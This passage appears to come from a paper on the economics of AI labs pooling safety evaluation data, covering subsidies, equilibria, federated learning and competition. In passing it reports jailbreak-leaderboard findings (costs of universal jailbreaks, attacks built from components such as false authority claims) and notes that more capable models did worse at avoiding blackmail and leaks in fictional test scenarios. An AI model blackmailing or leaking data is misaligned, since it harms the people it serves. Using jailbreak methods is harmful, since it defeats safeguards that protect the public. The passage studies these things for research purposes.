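A subsidy can make each lab take account of the value to the other lab that it otherwise ignores. If a funder pays s per unit contributed in Example A, a lab's best reply becomes 1 + s + xⱼ/4. A subsidy of 2 per unit raises each lab's equilibrium contribution to 4, the efficient level. The subsidy equals the marginal spillover at that level, because when both labs contribute 4, one more unit from Lab A is worth 1 + 4/4 = 2 to Lab B.

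A funder that measured the spillover before paying anything would set the subsidy too low, because the spillover grows as the pool grows. Each lab gets more out of the other's data when it has more of its own. At the original equilibrium, one more unit from one lab is worth only 4/3 to the other, and a subsidy of 4/3 raises contributions to about 3.1.

The subsidy is also expensive for what it achieves. The funder pays 16 in total, while the labs' joint payoff before subsidies rises by only about 3.6, from 4.4 to 8. The rest is a transfer to the labs. The labs could avoid needing outside money by agreeing to buy each other's data at a price of 2. When both contribute 4, the payments cancel and each lab keeps its payoff of 4. But the agreement would have to be binding, since each lab would owe money for whatever the other uploaded.

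Such a deal would still leave out the benefits to the public. Suppose each unit of data also reduces risks to outsiders by an amount worth 1. The efficient contribution, counting outsiders, is then 6, and reaching it requires a subsidy of 3.5. Each lab's payoff before subsidies would fall from 4 to 3, so the labs would have no reason to agree on that level among themselves.

Real labs differ in their costs and in how useful their data are to others, so the right subsidy would differ between labs too. Ohayon and colleagues show how hard a similar calculation can be in their model of an online platform. Every set of fixed shares for the creators leads to a Pareto-best equilibrium, but some sets lead to much better content than others. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and even getting close can be hard. They found methods that come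 close in special cases, including large networks with random connections.

*R&D Networks*, by König, Liu and Zenou, is a closer precedent for the subsidy itself. It derives the best subsidies for firms that collaborate on research while competing for customers, and estimates the model with data on actual collaborations. Research in the model lowers the firms' production costs, so the paper's figures would not apply to safety testing.

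### When the best equilibrium is efficient

Example B, in which three labs each choose whether to share, has an efficient equilibrium. If all three share, each gets 5 and the total is 15. The total is 6 if two share, 1 if one shares and 0 if none do. No lab gets more than 5 in any outcome, so none could gain from a change.

An equilibrium in which every lab contributes its maximum is efficient, because in any other outcome some labs contribute less and none contributes more. With positive spillovers, a lab can only lose when others contribute less. It cannot make up for that loss by lowering its own contribution, because its maximum was already a best reply to the others' maximum contributions. Hakim and colleagues use the same argument as one step in a longer proof about data exchange.

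The upper limit has to be real, however. If the model in Example A allowed contributions only up to 1, both labs would contribute 1 and get 1.75 each, but that outcome would be efficient only because the model excluded every better one. Sharing existing data has a real limit, since a lab cannot share more results than it has. New testing has no similar limit short of the lab's whole budget, so labs could share every existing transcript and still run too few tests.

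An equilibrium can be inefficient even when some labs are at a limit. If two labs can still adjust their contributions smoothly, both gain when both contribute slightly more, and nobody else loses. Labs can also be at the wrong end of the range, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dubey's condition that some player be at a vertex is therefore necessary for efficiency in typical smooth games, but not sufficient.

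With two labs, a limit on one of them can produce an outcome that is Pareto-efficient even though both would do better if one paid the other to contribute more. Suppose only Lab A in Example A has a limit of 1. Lab B then contributes 1.25, which gives it the highest payoff it could get in any outcome. The outcome is Pareto-efficient because any change would hurt Lab B. But if Lab B contributed 2.5, Lab A would gain about 1.56 and Lab B would lose only 0.78, so Lab A could pay Lab B enough to make both better off.

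The best equilibrium can also be efficient below the upper limit if payoffs are not smooth. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, discuss a game in which the benefit depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Something similar could happen if two labs want to compare their models on the same test items, since the comparison covers only items that both have run. As an illustration, let each lab's payoff be

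4 × (the lower of the two contributions) − xᵢ²/2.

Each lab then matches the other up to 4 and never goes higher, so every pair of equal contributions from 0 to 4 is an equilibrium. When both contribute 4, each gets 8, the most it can get in any outcome. Lab A still ignores the value its next unit would have for Lab B, but that value is zero unless Lab B also adds a unit. The labs may still settle at a much lower equilibrium, a danger economists have studied in many laboratory experiments.

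One-for-one data exchange, the contract that Hakim and colleagues study, is efficient for a related reason. Suppose two identical labs each pay 8 per unit of data, and one more unit is worth 12 − t to a lab that already has access to t units. In an open pool, a lab stops when 12 − t = 8. The pool then holds 4 units, for example 2 from each lab, and each lab gets a payoff of 24. Under one-for-one exchange, a lab that matches the other's next unit gains access to two units but pays for only one. It is willing to continue until 2(12 − t) = 8, or t = 8. Each lab then contributes 4 units and gets a payoff of 32, the highest they can get by contributing equal amounts.

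The largest equilibrium, here the one where everyone has access to the most data, is efficient even when participants differ. The least willing participant already collects as much as it would want if everybody else matched it, so collecting more would make it worse off. This result requires everyone to exchange data with everyone else. If some pairs refuse, as competitors might, a Pareto-best equilibrium may not exist.

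In another class of games, every equilibrium is efficient. Ray and Vohra (2018), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study players who care about their own actions and other players' payoffs, but not directly about other players' actions. A pool of evaluation data does not fit this description, because a lab that receives a new attack can use it to fix its own model whether or not the lab that found it benefited from the work.

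### Stuck too low, or too little at best

Cooper and John set out to explain unemployment. When a firm expands, it raises incomes and so increases demand for other firms' products, but it ignores this benefit to them. In Cooper and John's basic model, identical players each choose a level of effort, and two separate kinds of loss can occur.

One loss is underprovision. If spillovers are positive at an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same effort, everyone would be better off at some higher common level. This is true even of the best equilibrium. The other loss is coordination failure. When there are several such equilibria, everyone prefers those with more effort, but the economy can get stuck at a low one because nobody gains by being the first to do more.

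Spillovers alone are enough to cause underprovision. Getting stuck in a worse equilibrium also requires complementarity strong enough to produce several equilibria. Complementarity therefore adds a way for a pool to fail without removing the problem of underprovision. The term "coordination failure" can blur this difference. Cooper and John introduce it as a gain people miss by not changing their behaviour together, which could describe either loss, but economists now mostly use it for being stuck in a worse equilibrium.

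Example C, constructed for illustration, has both losses. Two labs each contribute nothing, some or a lot, and the table gives one lab's payoff.

| The lab's own contribution | Other lab: nothing | Other lab: some | Other lab: a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Some | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| A lot | −6 | 1 | 5 |

Contributions are complements, so each lab gains more from increasing its contribution when the other contributes more. Spillovers are positive, so each lab also benefits from the other's contributions. There are two equilibria: both labs contribute nothing and get 0 each, or both contribute some and get 3 each. Each would get 5 if both contributed a lot, but that is not an equilibrium. Labs that contribute nothing therefore lose 3 each because they are stuck in the worse equilibrium, and another 2 each because even the better equilibrium has too little sharing.

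The labs may be able to recover the 3 just by talking. If each lab believes the other's promise to contribute some, neither has a reason to break its own. But if a lab believes the other's promise to contribute a lot, it does better by contributing only some, which gives it 6 instead of 5. Recovering the last 2 therefore requires changing the payoffs, through a subsidy or a binding contract.

Even then, the labs may need to coordinate. If a funder pays 1.5 to each lab that contributes a lot, both labs contributing a lot becomes an equilibrium, but the two old equilibria remain, just as "none share" remains an equilibrium under a small grant in Example B. This payment could still be enough if the labs also had good reason to believe each other's promises to contribute a lot.

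## Whether contributions of evaluation data reinforce or replace one another

The theorems about a largest and Pareto-best equilibrium apply only if a lab has more reason to contribute when other labs contribute more. Whether this holds for evaluation data depends on how separate contributions combine into safety. Labs looking for the same flaws mostly save each other work, while labs that each hold part of a pattern may need each other's data to see it. The examples below are constructed for illustration and assume that the labs do not compete. Each lab cares about its own costs and its own model's safety, and loses nothing when the other lab's model improves.

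### Searching for the same flaws

Suppose two labs' models share a flaw. Lab A's red team finds it with probability p₁ and Lab B's with probability p₂, independently of each other. The pool misses the flaw only if both teams miss it, so the pool contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

The cross-partial derivative is −1, so each lab's search lowers the value of the other's. If each lab's team has a 50% chance of success, Lab B's search adds 50 percentage points to the chance that at least one team succeeds when Lab A does not search, and 25 when it does. More testing raises a team's chance of success, so the labs' contributions are strategic substitutes too.

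Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, study a version with many participants and many things to find. Each participant draws examples from a set of possible cases. The jointly trained model handles a case correctly if anyone has drawn it, and otherwise guesses with an even chance of being right. Let q_jx be the probability that one draw by participant j turns up case x, and let θ_j be the number of j's draws. Participant i's expected accuracy is then

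1 − ½ Σₓ q_ix Πⱼ (1 − q_jx)^θ_j.

The product is the probability that nobody has drawn case x. An extra draw helps only if nobody has drawn x yet, so it is worth most when nobody has drawn anything.

Real searches for vulnerabilities may overlap more than independent ones would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran on the safeguards of leading models in June and July 2026. FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, such as false claims of authority or unusual text encodings. A program combined the components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. The red-teamer's attacks succeeded far more often, but both sets worked best against mostly the same targets. Across ten pairings of a vulnerable model with a type of harm, the two sets' success rates had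 a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. This suggests that two red teams would duplicate much of each other's work, although they would probably overlap less if they did not start from the same components.

Labs can avoid duplication by searching in different places, but this does not make their contributions strategic complements. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) points out that the value of a participant's data depends on both its quantity and how well it complements the other participants' data, in the sense of covering different ground. If Lab A finds only biological attacks and Lab B finds only cyberattacks, the pool is worth the sum of the two, and neither lab's search changes the value of the other's next attack. The cross-partial is therefore zero, so the variety makes the pool more useful to both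 labs without giving either more reason to add to it.

### A pool in which only the total matters

The simplest model of a pool treats all data as interchangeable. If the pool holds X units in total and is worth V(X) to each lab, the cross-partial derivative of that value with respect to two labs' contributions is V″(X), the rate at which the value of one more unit changes as the pool grows. Where data have diminishing returns, V″(X) is negative and contributions are substitutes.

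Most models of data sharing assume that contributions replace one another, meaning that the more data a firm already has, the less it gains from additional data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, assume that a firm with n data points has production costs of a + b/n^β per unit of output, where β is above 0 and at most 1. With β = 1, going from 100 data points to 200 saves b/200 per unit. Adding another 100 saves only b/600, a third as much.

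Suppose a pool of X units of evaluation data is worth 6X − X²/2 to each of two labs, and each unit costs its producer 2. The next unit is worth 6 − X to a lab, so each lab is willing to contribute until 6 − X = 2, when the pool holds 4 units. Any division of those 4 units between the labs is an equilibrium. The efficient total is 5 units, because the next unit's value to both labs together equals its cost when 2(6 − X) = 2.

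| Outcome | Lab A's payoff | Lab B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A supplies all 4 units | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Each lab supplies 2 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Each lab supplies 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The loss from underprovision is only 1 out of 25 here, but how the labs divide the work makes a much larger difference to each of them. A lab that supplies everything gets 8, the same as it would get with no pool, and the other lab gets twice as much.

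A lab working alone would also produce 4 units, so the pool saves the labs money without giving them more data. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. If every participant gets the benefit of all the data, only the participant with the lowest cost per data point contributes, and it contributes as much as it would have alone. They warn that a law requiring makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data could fail because each maker would then collect less.

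That extreme result depends on constant costs. If each additional unit cost a lab more than the one before, as when a red team works overtime, several labs would contribute, but each would still contribute less when the others contributed more.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian analysed the general problem in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). In their model, moving money from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. If a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the good, they reduce their gifts by the same amount. Even outside data has this effect in the two-lab example, where the labs reduce their own total from 4 to 3 if a government institute adds 1 unit.

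### Reversing one lab's order

As in the oil-drilling game, reversing the order of one player's strategies can make a two-player game of substitutes supermodular. In the two-lab pool, replacing Lab B's contribution x_B with −x_B changes the cross-partial from −1 to +1, so the theorems about largest and smallest equilibria apply. Under the new order, Lab A supplies all 4 units in the largest equilibrium, and Lab B supplies them all in the smallest.

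The theorems no longer give reason to hope for a large pool, because both equilibria contain the same amount of data, and each is the best for one lab and the worst for the other. The theorem about growing incentives does not apply either, because a grant for every unit contributed gives Lab A a reason to move up in the new order and Lab B a reason to move down. Reversing an order also may not help when there are three or more players, as Yildiz's example of competing producers showed.

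The oil-drilling game of Milgrom and Roberts adds the option of waiting. Two firms have neighbouring tracts with the same unknown value v, and drilling costs c. A firm that drills at once gets v − c, which may be negative. A firm that waits while its neighbour drills learns v and then drills only if this is profitable, so it gets the larger of v − c and zero, reduced slightly for the delay. For simplicity, Milgrom and Roberts assume that if neither firm drills at once, the game ends with no profit for either.

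Suppose each tract is worth 10 or nothing with equal probability, drilling costs 4, and delay reduces profits by a tenth.

| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour drills at once |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from drilling at once | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff from waiting | 0 | 2.7 |

A firm gains 1 by drilling at once if its neighbour waits, but loses 1.7 by doing so if its neighbour drills. In each of the two equilibria without random choices, one firm drills and the other waits, and each firm would rather be the one that waits. In Milgrom and Roberts's full version, each firm also has a private geological report, and its strategy is a rule for which reports are good enough to justify drilling at once.

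Testing a new kind of model could follow the same pattern. Suppose two labs are about to release models that remember past conversations, and neither knows whether memory creates a serious weakness. A thorough investigation is expensive and may find nothing. If Lab A investigates, finds nothing and uploads its results, Lab B can skip the work. A faster and more open pool makes waiting more attractive, so sharing could delay the first test of a new risk.

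### Weakest links and best shots

Contributions can also combine so that safety depends on the lowest one. Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), imagined an island where each landowner builds one stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than their neighbours, and everyone has more reason to build when the others do. The earlier example in which two labs' benefits depended on the lower of their contributions was also a weakest-link game.

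Misuse of AI partly has this structure, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. The strength of safeguards also varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its July tests, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The estimate was $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would cost at least $14,000.

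More recent tests also show a gap between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a public red-teaming contest in November 2026, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

Weakest-link harm makes the labs' safeguards reinforce each other, but not necessarily their contributions of data. Suppose the strength of a lab's safeguards equals its own engineering work plus the amount of data in the pool, and harm depends on the lab with the weaker safeguards. Only the weaker lab's engineering reduces harm, so a lab has no reason to do more engineering than the other. But a unit of data strengthens both labs' safeguards, whoever supplies it. Its value does not depend on how much the other lab uploads, and if data had diminishing returns, its value would fall as the pool grew. A strong lab can therefore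 help a weak one through the pool without waiting for it to contribute.

FAR.AI's results also suggest that more data might not help the weakest developers much. According to the announcement, every weakness involved a known class of attack that other developers already defended against using publicly described methods. The weaker developers seem to have lacked engineering effort or motivation more than information. But the tests could not settle this, because FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources and left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, against which private data might be more useful.

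The weakest link may also be outside the pool. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst in Gray Swan's tests. In the earlier weakest-link example, each of two labs received 4 times the lower contribution, minus xᵢ²/2, where xᵢ is its own contribution. The labs could sustain contributions of 4 each, which gave each lab 8. If an outside developer stays at 1 and also counts towards the minimum, neither lab gains by contributing more than 1, and at 1 each gets 3.5.

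It is too pessimistic to assume that overall safety is only as high as that of the weakest model, because some attackers give up or get caught before they find that model, and a weakly defended model is less dangerous if it has little dangerous knowledge. But the more the overall risk depends on developers outside the group, the less reason members have to contribute, even if their contributions reinforce one another.

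In Hirshleifer's opposite case, the best shot, only the highest contribution counts. His example is several missile batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit is enough. A good test can work the same way. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI announcement, reports that its red-teaming of GPT-5 and its disclosure of a benchmark on attempts at persuasion led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. One organisation's work served two developers, and neither needed to build a second version of the benchmark.

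Best-shot contributions are strong substitutes. If each lab receives 4 times the higher contribution, with the same cost as before, one lab contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing. The contributor gets 8 and the other lab gets 16, the same payoffs as in the two-lab pool when only one lab contributes.

### When data are more useful together

Returns to data can increase before they diminish. Karimireddy and colleagues allow for a minimum viable dataset, below which data are worthless because the resulting model is too inaccurate to use. Near that minimum, one participant's contribution can greatly increase the value of another's. The same could be true of incident reports, if three odd cases from one lab look like accidents but ten cases from several labs reveal a common cause.

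If the pool needs a minimum amount of data to be useful, contributions reinforce each other only until it reaches that minimum. Suppose each of three labs can share one batch of reports at a cost of 2. One batch reveals nothing, two reveal a pattern worth 5 to every lab, and a third adds nothing more.

| Other labs sharing | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 1 | +3 |
| 2 | −2 |

A lab's gain from sharing rises and then falls as more of the other labs share, so the labs' choices are neither always complements nor always substitutes. The game has an equilibrium in which no lab shares, and others in which exactly two labs share, whichever two they are. All three sharing is not an equilibrium, because each lab would gain 2 by stopping. Each pair leaves out a different lab, so no equilibrium has every lab contributing at least as much as it does in all the others. This game therefore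 lacks the theorem's largest equilibrium, even though one lab's sharing sometimes increases another's gain from sharing.

Expertise is a more lasting source of reinforcement. A list of attacks is more useful to a lab with an experienced red team, which can see why an attack worked and adapt it to a different model. Developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks, so the underlying trick is what carries over, as Timm and colleagues explain.

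Their tests give some idea of how much skill matters. With the same set of components, random combination produced universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in 63 of 1,000 tries (about 6%), while the red-teamer's choices produced them in 385 of 500 (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. Because the tests compare one expert with a random process, the gap is little evidence of how much a good red team differs from an average one.

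To see how expertise and duplication combine, add a term to each lab's payoff in the two-lab pool:

6X − X²/2 + g·x_A·x_B − 2xᵢ.

The number g measures how much a lab's own testing helps it use the other lab's data. The cross-partial is now g − 1, so contributions are complements only if g is greater than 1, meaning that the benefit of expertise outweighs the duplication. Contributions were complements in Example A because it had a similar expertise term and no duplication.

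The term also assumes that a lab gains expertise by producing data *for the pool*. But a lab could build a skilled red team, read everything the others upload and keep its own results private. Others' contributions would then give it more reason to test but no more reason to share.

Decisions to adopt a common format reinforce each other more clearly. Milgrom and Roberts list the adoption of interface standards among their examples of supermodular games, because a standard is often worth more to each manufacturer when more of the others use it. AI developers may be getting such a standard for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, has proposed a common severity scale that takes into account how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to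 use. A lab that rates its findings this way gains more if other labs do too, because it can then see which of their findings need attention first.

Labs choose whether to adopt a common format separately from how much data to share, and the two choices could move in opposite directions. A common format makes Lab B's data easier for Lab A to use, but also makes that data a closer substitute for data that Lab A would otherwise produce.

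### Making access depend on contribution

Even if evaluation data replace one another, the rules of a pool can make a lab gain more from sharing when others share. Suppose each of three labs already holds one unit of data, a collection of X units is worth 6X − X²/2 to a lab, and sharing lowers a lab's payoff by 3 because of what the data disclose. In an open pool, a lab can read the data others share whether or not it contributes, so sharing always leaves it 3 worse off. If only contributors may read the pool, a lab's gain from sharing increases with the number of other contributors.

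| Other labs sharing | Gain from sharing, open pool | Gain from sharing, closed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 5 |

The closed pool makes joining a strategic complement, meaning that a lab has more reason to join when other labs do. But returns still diminish, so a lab that has joined has less reason to run new tests as the pool grows.

A stricter rule ties each participant's access to the amount it contributes. Karimireddy and colleagues designed one for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data. A participant that contributes no more data than it would have collected alone gets back only a model trained on its own data. Beyond that amount, each extra data point earns it an improvement in accuracy worth slightly more than the cost of collecting the data point. Once it has contributed enough,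 it gets the full benefit of everyone's data. If some participant would collect data on its own, this rule has only one equilibrium, which produces more data than any other rule that participants would accept.

Collecting the most data can mean collecting more than is efficient. In the two-lab pool, suppose data beyond 6 units does no harm but adds no value. Each lab would then contribute 5 units under this rule, for a total of 10, compared with an efficient total of 5. Each lab's payoff would be 18 − 10 = 8, no better than working alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that participants never gain from the rule, because it turns everything they could have saved into more data. The researchers see this as a benefit to the people who use the resulting models, but labs deciding whether to join would have little reason to agree.

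A gentler rule leaves the labs better off. Suppose a lab gets full access if it uploads at least 2.5 units, and none otherwise. If the other lab uploads 2.5, a lab that does the same gets a payoff of 12.5, compared with 8 from working alone. Neither lab wants to upload more, because another unit is worth only 1 to it and costs 2. The efficient total is therefore an equilibrium, but whoever sets the threshold has to know the cost and value of the data.

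One-for-one exchange, the contract that Hakim and colleagues study, needs less information because each pair of participants swaps equal amounts. But it does not make contributions complements in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example, one more unit is worth 12 − t to a lab with access to t units. Suppose Lab A contributes 3.

- If Lab B contributes 1, Lab A has access to 4 units, and its next unit is worth 8.
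- If Lab B contributes 2, Lab A has access to 5, and its next unit is worth 7.
- If Lab B contributes 4, Lab A has access to 6, and its next unit brings one of Lab B's with it. Together they are worth about 12.

Lab B's contribution lowers the value of Lab A's next unit of data while Lab B is behind, and raises it once Lab B is ahead. Hakim and colleagues get a supermodular game only after transforming the participants' strategies. When some pairs cannot trade, the transformed game is not supermodular either, but an adapted version of their method still finds efficient outcomes.

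All these rules require measuring contributions, which is difficult for attacks. Timm and colleagues calculate that their 67 components allow more than 100 million valid combinations. A lab could meet almost any quota of attack prompts by generating variations on one idea. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats every data point as equally valuable and would need some check against fake data.

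### What followed in federated learning

Federated learning has the most developed theory of what happens when organisations choose how much data to contribute. In the 2021 model by Blum and colleagues, each participant needs to reach a certain accuracy and wants to collect as little data as possible. An arrangement is stable if nobody can contribute less and still reach their own target. The efficient plan may rely heavily on a few participants whose data help everyone, but those participants stop contributing once they reach their own targets. Others then make up the difference with less useful data.

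The group can therefore collect too much data, and from the wrong participants. In some cases the best stable arrangement needs many times as much data as the efficient plan, and this ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of participants. Going from 25 to 100 participants would roughly double the ratio. Blum and colleagues also found that a standard training method was far from stable, since many participants could have cut their contributions to between 1% and 25% of the assigned level.

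The 2022 rule by Karimireddy and colleagues dealt with free riding but assumed that everyone's data were interchangeable. In *Incentives in Federated Learning*, Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues looked for rules that maximise the participants' total welfare instead of the amount of data, and used payments between participants that add up to zero.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, returned to the case where it matters who supplies the data. In their example, Alice and Bob each need to see two kinds of case, but Alice's data are almost all of one kind and Bob's are almost all of the other. If the rarer kind makes up 2% of each person's data, one example from each of them covers both kinds about 96% of the time. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 50 examples on average to see one case of her rarer kind. Both situations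 are equilibria, and the second requires far more examples.

Alice and Bob's data complement each other about as well as data can. Even so, their contributions are strategic substitutes, because Alice collects less when Bob collects more. They resemble two labs with a fixed safety target, such as passing a particular test before release. Each lab would use the other's data to reach the target while collecting less of its own, and would stop collecting once it got there.

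Procaccia and colleagues also show that the best equilibrium can be worse than cooperation by an arbitrarily large factor, and that sometimes there is no equilibrium in which everyone chooses a definite amount. They propose that a planner decide how much each participant contributes and reimburse the participant's costs, so that participants have no reason to misreport what kind of data they have.

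### Sorting the types of evaluation data

No study appears to have measured how one AI developer's contributions change another's incentive to contribute, so the table is mostly judgement, informed by the models and tests above. It assumes an open pool and no competition.

| Type of data | Likely effect on other labs' contributions | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Replace | Different searches tend to find the same weak points | FAR.AI's tests, extended by judgement |
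| Incident reports | Reinforce at first, then replace | A rare fault may take several cases to recognise, after which more cases add little | Judgement |
| Test methods | Replace when labs develop them, reinforce when labs adopt them | One good method can serve everyone, and a shared method makes results comparable | The theory of standards and FAR.AI's persuasion benchmark |
| Results on dangerous abilities | Replace as early warnings, reinforce as comparisons | One lab's warning can save another the search, but comparisons need results from several labs | The drilling game and judgement |

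Attack prompts are the clearest case against the premise that contributions reinforce one another. The main exception is an attack that works on only one lab's model. Other labs learn little from such an attack, so it neither replaces nor reinforces their work. In FAR.AI's tests, some techniques raised success rates across both vulnerable models and all types of harm, while others helped only in some cases.

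Test items can also leak into training data, and a model that has seen a test's questions may do well without being any safer. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason. Each lab that joins a pool is another place from which items could leak, so a larger pool may make its items less reliable. This gives labs a reason to hold back their best ones.

A pool's operators could learn more about whether contributions reinforce or replace one another by releasing a batch of outside data to some labs before others and comparing how much new testing the two groups then contribute. Watching labs join would be less informative, because a rush to share after a public scare could look like labs encouraging one another when they are all responding to the same news. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) gives a model in which a public event makes many participants act almost at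 once, even though their actions are substitutes.

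## What changes when developers compete for the same capabilities

In the previous section's examples, a lab loses nothing when its rival's model improves. This assumption is reasonable for data that only make a model safer. But AI developers sell to many of the same customers, and some evaluation data would also help a competitor build a more capable product. Economists call the resulting loss of profit business stealing.

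### How safety data can improve a rival's product

Shared evaluation data can help a rival most directly as training material. Many tests for dangerous abilities consist of a task and a program that grades the result, such as a piece of vulnerable software and a check on whether the model broke in. Developers also train models on graded tasks, rewarding the attempts that pass, so a rival that receives a set of hacking tests could use it to train its own model to hack. Transcripts of a strong model solving hard problems can likewise be used to train a weaker model to solve them.

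Records of failures help competitors less directly. If Lab A reports that its model loses track of instructions in long documents, Lab B learns where its own product is probably weak, and perhaps how far Lab A has progressed. Some safety methods are also selling points. Customers are more likely to let a model handle their email if it ignores malicious instructions hidden in messages.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, show how closely the two kinds of data can be connected. They trained an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They made safety tasks by adding hazards, such as deceptive pop-ups or phishing pages, to ordinary tasks, while keeping the user's request and the program that checks the work. Anyone who receives such a safety task therefore also receives an ordinary training task with an automatic grader.

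The researchers combined demonstrations of ordinary tasks, of tasks completed despite a hazard, and of refusals. The refusals produced most of the improvement in avoiding attacks, while the hazard demonstrations helped the agent keep its skill at ordinary tasks. Further training on ordinary tasks raised the agent's success rate from 49.7% to 54.2%, and its rate of avoiding attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. A competitor would probably gain more commercially from the hazard demonstrations than from the refusals.

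### How far safety tests measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety tests with general capability across 26 chat models. They combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. In the table, 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

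| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

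For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The tests at the top of the table are therefore hard to distinguish from capability tests, while those at the bottom measure something else.

More recent evidence also varies from test to test, and even between ways of scoring the same test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, models judged whether records of an AI agent's actions were unsafe. A score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. More capable models also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

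These studies compare scores, so they can show that a test measures capability but not that training on its data would improve capability. No study appears to have measured how much one lab's evaluation data improves a rival's product. The overlap is probably greatest for tests of dangerous abilities, where the same skill often makes a model both dangerous and commercially useful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor can also help someone cause harm. The overlap is probably smallest for tests of refusals and of bad tendencies such as flattery.

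### What a better rival costs

The model in Tsoy and Konstantinov makes it possible to calculate the loss from business stealing. Two firms each decide how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. If firm i produces q_i and firm j produces q_j, firm i can charge

p_i = 1 − q_i − γq_j.

The number γ measures how similar the firms' products are. At 0 the firms serve separate markets, and near 1 customers see almost no difference between them. Firm i pays c_i for each unit it produces, and better data lower this cost. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that data that improve the product instead of lowering its cost have an equivalent effect in this model. The assumption that firms choose quantities only roughly describes AI developers, although they do have to commit to computing capacity before they can sell its use.

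Firm i earns (1 − q_i − γq_j − c_i)q_i, which is highest when q_i = (1 − c_i − γq_j)/2. Solving this equation together with the matching one for firm j gives

q_i = (2 − γ − 2c_i + γc_j)/(4 − γ²),

and firm i's profit is q_i². The term γc_j represents business stealing. When firm j's cost falls, firm j produces more, and firm i sells less at a lower price. If γ = 1 and both firms start with a cost of 0.4, a fall in one firm's cost to 0.3 reduces the other's profit from 0.04 to 0.0278, a loss of 31%.

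Cost reductions are also strategic substitutes. Let k_i be the amount by which firm i lowers its cost. The cross-partial derivative of its profit with respect to k_i and k_j is

−4γ/(4 − γ²)²,

which is negative whenever γ is above zero. A firm facing a stronger rival sells fewer units, so it saves less from each reduction in the cost per unit. In the example, lowering its own cost from 0.4 to 0.3 is worth 0.0311 to a firm whose rival still has a cost of 0.4, but 0.0267 if the rival has already reached 0.3.

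Competition can therefore make contributions substitutes even if no two labs find the same flaw. It can also make spillovers negative, which removes the other condition for a Pareto-best equilibrium. Whether either happens depends on how much of a lab's data reaches its rival.

### Producing data when some of it leaks

Suppose each lab decides how much evaluation data to produce, and a fraction φ (the Greek letter phi) reaches the other lab whatever it does, through publications, departing staff or the rules of a pool. Lab i produces x_i, measured by how much it reduces the lab's own cost. If both labs start with a cost of c, lab i's cost becomes c − x_i − φx_j. Its output is then

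q_i = [(2 − γ)(1 − c) + (2 − γφ)x_i + (2φ − γ)x_j]/(4 − γ²).

The rival's data affect lab i in two ways. The part that leaks helps lab i lower its cost, which adds 2φ. But all of the data help the rival, which subtracts γ. Spillovers are therefore positive exactly when φ is greater than γ/2.

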